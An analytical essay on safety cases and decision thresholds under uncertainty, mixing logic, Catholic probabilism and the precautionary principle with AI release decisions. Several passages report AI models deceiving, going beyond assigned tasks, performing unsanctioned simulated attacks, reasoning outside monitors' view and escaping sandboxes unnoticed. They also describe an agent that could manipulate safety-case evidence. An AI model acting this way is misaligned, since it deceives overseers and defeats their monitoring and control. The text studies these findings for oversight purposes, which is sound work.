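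When people can foresee only the next step, they also need to be able to recover if that step is a mistake. Their existing concepts may fail altogether; the method's term for this is "rupture". If nobody can understand an advanced AI well enough to control it, that is useful to know before building one.

The trial was small, with four people working on it for 12 weeks, supported by a team leader and the method's developer. They designed the tests of understanding but nobody took them, so there is no evidence yet that the tests can distinguish an executive who understands a case from one who has only read it.

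### Who had to be convinced

In the RobotCorp exercise, the agent stays out of the product unless the chief executive is convinced. Real decisions don't always have such a clear default. Google had to convince only itself that it could use Gemini 2.5 internally. The outside review appeared in 2026, after Google had released newer models, so the reviewers' doubts came too late to delay Gemini 2.5, though they could improve later safety cases.

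OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra had a stricter default. On September 28, 2026, the company confirmed that it wouldn't release the model, which had been planned for October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that people had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks without human help. Better performance did not make up for the failed safety tests. OpenAI did not accept the claim that releasing the model was safe, so it defaulted to not releasing it.

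But only OpenAI had to be convinced. It set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result, and it could have reached the opposite conclusion from the same evidence.

Whether a test result defeats a safety case depends on what the case relies on. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it in September. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model carried out unauthorized attacks in simulated exercises more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, so the result defeats the claim that the model wouldn't attempt an attack, but not the claim that the filters would stop one.

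OpenAI has since proposed a default that would apply before release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day it confirmed the cancellation, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Without it, the run would stop. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

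Outside auditors may soon have a role too. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire auditors by December 31, 2026, with January dates for control standards and board reviews. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the underlying agreement "nonbinding".

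A company can meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor, even if it hasn't convinced the auditor that a release is safe. The accord is nonbinding, so it gives an auditor's objection no legal force, and the company still decides whether to release. The company also chooses the auditor, so it could look for a lenient one. In Britain, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that the institute isn't seeking to mandate requirements for developers either.

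Auditors also need enough time and computing power. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes how the pace of development and the cost of computing are making it harder for researchers to evaluate the most advanced models. If an auditor hasn't finished by launch day, the company has to decide whether to treat the absence of an objection as approval.

### When accepted evidence weakens

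A defeater can also appear after everyone has accepted a case. Many AI safety cases depend on monitoring, in which another AI system checks an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) called the ability to monitor models a core pillar of the company's safety cases, but predicted that models would become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they became more intelligent.

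The following month, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make monitoring work are weakening. The accompanying technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, notes that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives the main results:

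- **Reasoning without writing it down.** GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.
- **Controlling what the reasoning shows.** Recent models are better at leaving out specified content when told to, though they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.
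- **Escaping unnoticed.** Researchers told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can do. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions. The figure for earlier models was below 15%.

The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

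Suppose the bank upgrades its coding agent to a newer model. The old test result is still true, but the monitor may not catch the new model's changes as often, so the result no longer supports the monitor claim. The bank can't accept the top claim again until it repeats the test. Relying on two monitors would make the case no safer if both read the agent's written reasoning, since a model that stops writing down its plans would get past both.

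Developers can now foresee this weakening, so a case that meets the standard of Assurance 2.0 has to allow for it in advance. RobotCorp's three-month limit and its rule about new model versions are one way to do this.

### Approving something under a skeptical standard

Critics may object that a skeptical standard would never approve anything, since someone can always think of another doubt. For example, one defeater in RobotCorp's table is that employees may change their behavior in unforeseeable ways as they get used to the agent. Barrett and colleagues rate it as serious and say that more evidence or better arguments can't resolve it. If RobotCorp had to answer every defeater, it could never deploy the agent.

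The bank could get around this by claiming less. It could let the agent edit only internal reports, or have an engineer approve every change to the payment software. The original defeater would then matter much less, because the top claim would no longer depend so heavily on the monitor. However, the bank would get less use out of the agent. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra only weeks after launching GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that a company can reject one model without rejecting them all.

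If doubt remains even about a smaller claim, a named person can openly accept the doubt and record why it is tolerable and what would change their mind. This is no longer strict skepticism, but it is better than deleting the doubt from the safety case to make the top claim seem justified.

### Who decides which doubts count

The opposite objection is that the standard is too easy to meet, because the people who write a safety case decide which defeaters to list, which ones are credible and when an answer is good enough. A developer that wants to launch next week has a reason to list fewer defeaters, treat fewer of them as credible and accept weaker answers.

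Barrett and colleagues try to counter this by looking for "pathological coherence", where a case is coherent only because its authors left out awkward facts or downplayed dissent. They found none, but they were judging their own work. Comparing their case with a British government report on insider threats was more productive, because it led them to risks they had missed, such as an AI manipulating employees or helping a malicious employee become more skilled.

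A company can estimate how many defeaters everyone has missed by having two groups search separately. Suppose the team that wrote the safety case finds 12, outside reviewers find 10, and 6 are on both lists. The reviewers found half of the team's defeaters, so if they also found about half of all defeaters, there are roughly 20 in total. The two lists contain 16 different defeaters, which leaves about 4 that nobody has found. If both groups tend to miss the same defeaters, the true number is higher.

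The outside reviewers also need the right to add a defeater that the authors can't remove without publishing an answer to it. Otherwise the authors can call an inconvenient doubt "not credible", and the grounded extension will be calculated without it.

An AI agent may influence which doubts come up. Barrett and colleagues warn that an agent inside a company could manipulate the evidence, shape the review or make the case too complicated for the decision-maker to follow. If the bank's coding agent helps write the safety case, the reviewers have to check its contribution as carefully as they check its code.

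## Matching the rule to the stakes

A bank might want every credible doubt answered before it lets an AI agent change its payment software, but accept some unanswered doubts before it lets the same agent edit internal reports. The evidence about the agent may be the same in both cases, but a mistake in a report does much less damage.

Horty considers a similar point as an objection to the yacht example. If the deposit were only one dollar, many people would tell the buyer to pay it, even though the claim that he will inherit is only a floating conclusion. In a 1994 paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Horty had already accepted floating conclusions where drawing conclusions is valuable and mistakes do little harm, and advised against them where mistakes do more harm.

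### Grades of support

Logicians traditionally sort statements into those that follow from the premises and those that don't, regardless of the consequences of a mistake. If the size of the deposit matters, this approach has to change. What follows could depend on the stakes, so that two buyers with the same letters but different deposits would draw different conclusions. Horty suggests that a logic could instead have several grades of support, with floating conclusions in a lower grade than claims that rest on a shared argument. Each buyer could then decide which grade is good enough.

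Elvang-Gøransson, Krause and Fox (2013), in *Dialectic reasoning with inconsistent information*, define five such grades for claims that people draw from conflicting premises:

- **Supported:** there is an argument for the claim, even if its premises contradict one another.
- **Plausible:** there is an argument for it whose premises are consistent.
- **Probable:** in addition, no argument with consistent premises supports the opposite claim.
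- **Confirmed:** in addition, no argument with consistent premises contradicts any premise of the argument for the claim.
- **Certain:** the claim is a truth of logic and needs no premises.

If each letter in the yacht case counts as one premise, then "the buyer inherits from at least one parent" is confirmed when the buyer has only the brother's letter. When the sister's letter arrives, the claim drops to probable, because the letters contradict each other but neither supports the opposite conclusion. "The buyer inherits from his father" is only plausible, since the brother denies it. The buyer could risk a dollar on a probable claim but insist on a confirmed one before paying a large deposit.

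If the views are the largest consistent selections of the premises, "plausible" means credulous acceptance, while "confirmed" covers only what follows from undisputed premises. How large a deposit has to be before the buyer should insist on a higher grade depends on what he could gain and lose, not on the grades themselves.

### The threshold

The formula that set the bar for refusals applies to other actions too. Let B be the benefit if all goes well, L the loss if the action causes harm, and p the probability of harm. If doing nothing brings neither benefit nor loss, acting has a positive expected value when

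p < B / (B + L).

Suppose the yacht is worth $10,000 more to the buyer than it costs. In the earlier calculation that allowed for a shared fault in the letters, the chance of inheriting nothing was 0.58% with the brother's letter alone and 7% with both.

| Deposit | Pay if the chance of inheriting nothing is below | Brother's letter only | Both letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 99.99% | Pay | Pay |
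| $50,000 | 16.7% | Pay | Pay |
| $200,000 | 4.8% | Pay | Don't pay |

The sister's letter lowers the buyer's confidence whatever the deposit is, but it changes his decision only if the deposit is above about $133,000. Both sides of the argument about the one-dollar deposit can therefore be right.

A rule that accepts any claim that is probable enough has known difficulties. For example, the 20 claims each pass a 95% threshold, but their conjunction doesn't. Kyburg (2013) argues in *Probabilistic Acceptance* that these difficulties are less severe than critics suggest, and sometimes less awkward than those of other nonmonotonic systems. The buyer can avoid the conjunction problem by applying the threshold once, to the overall chance of losing his deposit, instead of to each premise.

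### When one view should decide

Let a view's weight w be the probability that it is correct. If harm is certain on that view and impossible on every other, the overall probability of harm is w. The view should therefore block the action when w > B / (B + L), or equivalently when the loss L is more than (1 − w) / w times the benefit B. A view with a weight of 1% should block the action once the loss is more than 99 times the benefit. If harm is only 10% likely on that view, the loss has to be more than 999 times the benefit.

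In the opposite case, an action is safe on one view and certain to do harm on all the others. The probability of harm is 1 − w, so the one view should be enough to permit the action when w > L / (B + L). A view with a probability of 1% is enough when the benefit is more than 99 times the loss. Trying an old password on a locked photo archive is an example, since a wrong guess wastes a few seconds and a right one recovers years of pictures.

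Now take five equally weighted views, on each of which the action is either certain to do harm or certain not to.

| Loss compared with benefit | Views predicting harm that should block the action |
|---|---|
| More than 4 times | 1 of 5 |
| 1.5 to 4 times | 2 of 5 |
| 0.67 to 1.5 times | 3 of 5 |
| 0.25 to 0.67 times | 4 of 5 |
| Less than 0.25 times | 5 of 5 |

The top row is skeptical acceptance of "acting is safe", and the bottom row is credulous acceptance of it. Each rule therefore matches expected value at one end of the range of losses. In the middle, where losses and benefits are similar, a majority vote does better than either rule.

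These figures assume that one of the views is correct, but Horty doesn't assume this in his deeper form of skepticism. He imagines a conference where some economists predict a downturn because inflation will rise, and the rest predict one because prices will fall, but the two forces might cancel out. An investor who gives each forecast a 40% weight leaves a 20% chance that neither is right. If the economy would stay healthy in that case, the investor should sell only if selling needlessly would lose less than four times what selling in time would gain.

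Skeptical acceptance can also be too permissive at very high stakes. Suppose every reviewer on a panel calls a system safe, but there is a 2% chance that they have all missed a serious danger. Holding back is still better if the potential loss is more than 49 times the benefit.

### Reasons to depart from expected value

The probabilities may be unknown, but a rough range can be enough if all of it lies on one side of the threshold. If the range crosses the threshold, a worst-case rule such as Gamma-maximin can still select an option. The simplest such rule, maximin, uses no probabilities and picks the option with the best worst outcome. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* shows that ignoring probabilities can lead to a bad choice. If one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5, maximin picks the first, even if the outcome of 5 has only a 1% chance.

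The philosopher Stephen Gardiner recommends maximin only when reliable probabilities are unavailable, the decision-maker cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, the rejected options could have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats are realistic. Buying insurance is an everyday example.

People who give up on probabilities still have to choose among decision rules, and the rules can conflict. Sven Ove Hansson imagines a dying lake that might recover if someone adds iron acetate. The chemical would harm animals that drink the water, a loss of 5, while the death of the lake would be a loss of 12.

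| | Only the chemical saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the chemical | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin recommends doing nothing, because the worst outcome is then −12 rather than −17. Minimax regret, which minimizes the largest gap between what someone gets and what they could have got, recommends adding the chemical, because that gap is at most 5 if they add it and 7 if they don't. Expected value favors the chemical when the opinion in the first column has more than a 41.7% chance of being right. A defender of expected value can object that anyone who chooses without estimating that chance still acts as if it were above or below 41.7%.

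Irreversible harm seems to call for extra caution, and the guarantees for agents that ask a mentor before acting in unfamiliar situations reflect this. Suppose an action has a 95% chance of gaining 10 and a 5% chance of losing 100. Its expected value is 4.5, so acting is better than never acting. But if waiting a month loses 1 and a test during that month would reveal whether the action is harmful, waiting is worth 8.5. If people could instead undo most of the harm after a month, reducing the loss to 10, acting now would be worth 9 and they shouldn't wait. One objection to using a more cautious rule is that these figures are all expected values, so they show only that a decision-maker should count the option of waiting. Another is that failing to act can also be irreversible.

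Repetition seems to favor maximizing expected value when losses are small, since good and bad luck tend to even out over thousands of independent decisions. But repetition can be disastrous when a single loss ends the game. A gambler who repeatedly stakes everything on a bet with a 60% chance of doubling the money gains 20% per round on average. After ten rounds, the average is about six times the starting amount, but the gambler has a 99.4% chance of being bankrupt. Defenders of expected value can reply that money isn't what matters. If the calculation counts everything the gambler loses by going bankrupt, the bet may have a lower expected value than not betting.

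Someone who wants an agent to act can try to lower its estimate of the risk. If the agent acts only when it estimates the risk to be below 0.1%, and its current estimate is 0.2%, a convincing story that cuts the estimate to a third is enough. A fixed ban is harder to argue away, but the manipulator may argue that it doesn't apply, and it sometimes blocks honest users from doing something harmless. The developer can weigh these drawbacks against the expected number of successful manipulations when deciding whether to impose a ban. This is still an expected-value calculation, but the developer makes it before anyone tries to manipulate the agent.

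### The Catholic dispute over doubtful laws

In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, Catholic theologians argued over similar rules for what a person may do when experts disagree about whether an action is a sin. They called an opinion "probable" if it had respectable support, often from experts, so the word didn't refer to a number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability in Medieval and Renaissance Philosophy* (2014) explains that a claim and its opposite could both be probable, since different experts could hold each of them. A merchant unsure whether a contract was lawful might therefore find a probable opinion on each side.

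Theologians called the opinion that the law forbids an action the "safe" one. Their systems differed on when someone could act on the opposite opinion, that the action is allowed. Catholic Answers' *Probabilism* (2019) sets them out as follows:

| System | The opinion that the action is allowed must be |
|---|---|
| Tutiorism, or rigorism | Most probable, if not certain |
| Probabiliorism | More probable than the safe opinion |
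| Aequiprobabilism | About as probable, if the doubt is whether a law exists; more probable, if the doubt is whether a law has ended |
| Probabilism | Solidly probable, even if the safe opinion is more so |
| Laxism | Slightly probable |

Bartholomew Medina, a Dominican, first set out probabilism as a system in the late sixteenth century, and it soon became the common teaching. The Jansenists, a strict Catholic movement, adopted tutiorism, and Blaise Pascal attacked probabilism in his *Provincial Letters*. Popes then condemned both extremes, and the systems in between survived. Innocent XI condemned laxism in 1679, and in 1690 Alexander VIII condemned the claim that nobody may follow even the most probable of probable opinions.

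In the logicians' terms, tutiorism is close to skepticism about permission. Probabilism and laxism are both credulous about permission and differ mainly in which opinions they count as reasonable. Most probabilists wanted five or six learned and prudent theologians to have reached an opinion independently before it counted as reasonable. They excluded theologians who merely collected other people's opinions, so they had already seen the danger of treating repeated opinions as independent support. Critics replied that it isn't hard to find five or six serious authors who approve of something lax. *Christian Moral Principles* compares laxism to letting a child go from one authority to another until one absentmindedly says yes.

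Probabilists also had to stop people from combining incompatible opinions. If a priest wasn't sure whether Friday had ended, he could eat meat on the grounds that it probably had, or put off Friday's prayers on the grounds that it probably hadn't, but he couldn't do both on the same occasion. This restriction, the rule of choice, prevents the kind of mistake that Elga's agent makes by declining two bets for incompatible reasons.

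The main argument for probabilism was that a doubtful law doesn't bind, so the burden of proof falls on whoever says an action is forbidden. Probabilists added that ordinary people can't reliably tell which of two respectable opinions is more probable, so a rule that requires this is useless to them. Their opponents replied that a law isn't truly doubtful when the case for it is clearly stronger. They also thought people could rely on experts who had already compared the arguments.

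Even probabilists made exceptions when certain things were at stake. They didn't let anyone rely on a merely probable opinion about whether a sacrament was valid, except in cases of necessity. They also didn't allow it where another person's established rights were at risk. Someone who might still owe a debt had to pay at least a share of it, in proportion to the doubt.

Compensationism, a later system that won little support, came close to the threshold above. It required a benefit in proportion to the importance of the law and the probability that the law applied. Probabilists objected that this leads back to tutiorism, because without a benefit nobody could do anything that might be forbidden. The formula gives the same result, since the threshold is zero when B is zero. They also replied that liberty is itself a benefit, which keeps B above zero.

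The condemnations settled what Catholics could teach, but they aren't evidence about which rule leads to fewer mistakes.

### Inductive risk

Philosophers of science have debated whether the consequences of a mistake should also affect what scientists accept. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that they must. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. The risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one is called inductive risk.

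Douglas, in *Values in Science*, gives the example of a new treatment for a disease that is usually fatal and has no other treatment. Doctors can reasonably accept weaker evidence for it than they would for a mild disease. Suppose an untreated patient has a 90% chance of dying. If the drug works, that falls to 40%, and if it doesn't, side effects raise it to 100%. The patient should take the drug if it has more than a 16.7% chance of working. For a disease that kills 1% of patients, suppose the drug either prevents every death or raises the death rate to 11%. That drug would need about a 91% chance of working to be worth taking. A trial that leaves doctors 50% sure that a drug works would justify using the first drug but not the second.

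Richard Jeffrey objected that scientists needn't accept or reject anything, because they can report a probability and let other people decide what to do. Rudner had anticipated this objection, arguing that a scientist still has to accept that the evidence is strong enough to support that probability. Isaac Levi, who later developed E-admissibility, wanted scientists to apply the same standards of inference whatever the social consequences. In his view, the stakes determine what people should do, but not what scientists should believe. Philosophers still disagree about whether anyone has answered these objections.

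Jeffrey's approach would suit an AI safety review in one respect, because it lets customers judge the risk for their own use. If a reviewer reports a 2% chance of serious harm, one customer can use the model to draft emails while another decides against using it in a hospital. A reviewer who reports only "safe" has already applied some threshold, perhaps without knowing what the company will use the model for.

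But this doesn't remove every judgment about which errors are worse. Douglas points out that scientists face inductive risk earlier, when they classify ambiguous data. Suppose a tester reads 100 transcripts and finds that a model clearly lied in two and may have lied in six more. The tester could report a rate of 2% or 8%, depending on whether missing a lie seems worse than reporting one that didn't happen. Reporting both figures would let the reader choose, but only if the tester noticed that the six cases were ambiguous.

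### The precautionary principle

The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, states that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective ways of protecting the environment. A stronger statement from the 1998 Wingspread Conference calls for precautions even before scientists have fully established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the potentially harmful activity.

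The Rio version rejects skepticism about danger, since it doesn't let governments wait until the danger is beyond dispute. The Wingspread version is closer to credulous acceptance of danger, and its fallback is to hold back. Its supporters point to cases such as asbestos, where regulators waited for proof of harm until it was too late to prevent severe damage.

In *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein accepts that it can make sense to spend money to guard against a small chance of disaster, much as people buy insurance. But every option carries risks, so a government that tried to be cautious about all of them would have to forbid every step, "including no step at all". The sepsis patient's case is difficult for the same reason, since neither treatment nor discharge is safe on every view.

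According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of the precautionary principle reply that most versions cover only severe dangers, and that the risks of acting and not acting are rarely equal. This answers the charge of paralysis, but a regulator then has to compare the two risks, and the principle alone doesn't determine how. Sunstein also thinks the weak versions are trivial, because everyone already agrees that certainty isn't necessary to justify acting. Daniel Steel disagrees, because he thinks a weak version still rules out any method that would lead to inaction just because information is missing, such as a cost-benefit analysis that can't start without numerical probabilities.

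Martin Peterson has argued that the precautionary principle conflicts with reasonable conditions on rational choice. Stewart, in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, reports that some philosophers find his argument convincing and others don't. Boyer-Kassem, in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, attacks three of its premises. Alan Randall objects that Peterson tests the principle in cases where people can list every outcome and compare their likelihoods, although it is meant to help when they can't.

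Another proposal keeps the decision rule the same but gives more weight to evidence of danger than to evidence of safety. Critics warn that this would distort people's beliefs and slow science. The philosopher Stephen John replies that regulators, who mainly want to avoid harm, may need different standards of evidence from scientists, who want the truth. But regulators who raise their estimate of the probability of harm as a precaution, and then use a strict threshold, count the same worry twice.

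### When people disagree about the stakes

The threshold assumes everyone agrees on B and L. Suppose a company is deciding whether to release an AI model, and two groups of experts agree that releasing it has a 1% chance of causing harm. One group thinks the loss would be 50 times the benefit, which puts the threshold at about 2%, so the company should release the model. The other thinks the loss would be 1,000 times the benefit, which puts the threshold at 0.1%, so the company should not release it.

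If the company gives the groups weights of 90% and 10%, the average loss is 145 times the benefit and the threshold is 0.7%, so it should hold the model back. Averaging the two thresholds instead gives about 1.8%, which wrongly suggests releasing the model because it barely reflects how much larger the loss is on the minority view.

Averaging losses gives a lot of influence to whoever names the largest number. If a group with a weight of 0.1% puts the loss at a million times the benefit, it adds 1,000 times the benefit to the average loss. If the dispute is about facts, such as how many computers an attack would disable, the company can ask for evidence. The philosopher David Resnik points out that people can also be uncertain about values, such as whether to count losses in money, lives or species. These losses may have no common scale, in which case the company can't calculate an average.

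B and L may also fall on different people. Suppose a release would earn a company 100, while an accident would cost it 500 and the public 50,000. The company's threshold is 16.7% if it counts only its own loss, but about 0.2% if it counts everyone's. At a 5% risk, the company may sincerely conclude that the release is worth it, and so may a reviewer who uses the company's figures.

### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

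When L is enormous, the threshold becomes too small for anyone to check. If the loss is a trillion times the benefit, a one-in-a-trillion chance of harm is enough to stop the action. Almost anyone can invent a story of harm that nobody can show to be less likely than that. The skeptical rule has the same problem if such stories count as reasonable views.

Gardiner's condition that threats be realistic would exclude many of them, and Resnik similarly limits precautions to threats with some scientific support. Resnik adds that a threat can be plausible without being likely, so this test, unlike a probability cut-off, would still allow precautions against a well-supported but improbable catastrophe. Some defenders of precaution go further and hold that if a harm is large enough and scientifically plausible, its probability hardly matters.

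Catriona McKinnon defends precautions against catastrophic climate change by comparing the worst outcomes. If the precautions prove unnecessary, people will have wasted money they could have spent on something better. If people take no precautions and the catastrophe happens, survival may become very difficult. The argument is strong when the precaution costs only money. It is weaker when the precaution could plausibly cause a catastrophe of its own, because the worst outcomes may then be equally bad. The decision-maker has to ask whether the precaution raises or lowers the overall chance of catastrophe. If withholding an AI model prevents one kind of disaster but delays a defense against another, a worst-case argument that covers only one of them is incomplete.

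Estimates of very small risks should also account for mistakes in the reasoning behind them. Suppose a reviewer calculates a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, but one in 1,000 such calculations contains a serious error. If the true risk averages 1% when there is an error, the overall chance is about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the reviewer's figure. Checking the calculation for errors would then help more than refining it.

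### When holding back is costly

For the patient who may have sepsis, both treating and not treating can do harm. Let F be the loss from treating someone who doesn't need it and M the loss from missing a case. Treatment is better when the probability of sepsis is above F / (F + M). If a missed case is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, doctors should treat at any probability above 1%. A single view on which the patient certainly has sepsis then justifies treatment even if its weight is only 2%. If the two losses were equal, the doctors would need to be more than 50% sure.

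A regulator may face large losses whether it approves a product or waits. Suppose a new vaccine has a 1% chance of causing 10,000 deaths, and delaying it for more tests has a 20% chance of letting an outbreak kill 5,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 100 if the regulator approves the vaccine now and 1,000 if it waits. A regulator that required every expert to call the vaccine safe would probably wait.

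Some philosophers would defend waiting on moral grounds. John suggests that a government's duty not to harm people is stronger than its duty to help them, so deaths from a vaccine it approved might count for more than deaths from an outbreak it failed to stop. On these figures, the regulator should wait only if each death from the vaccine counts for more than ten deaths from the outbreak.
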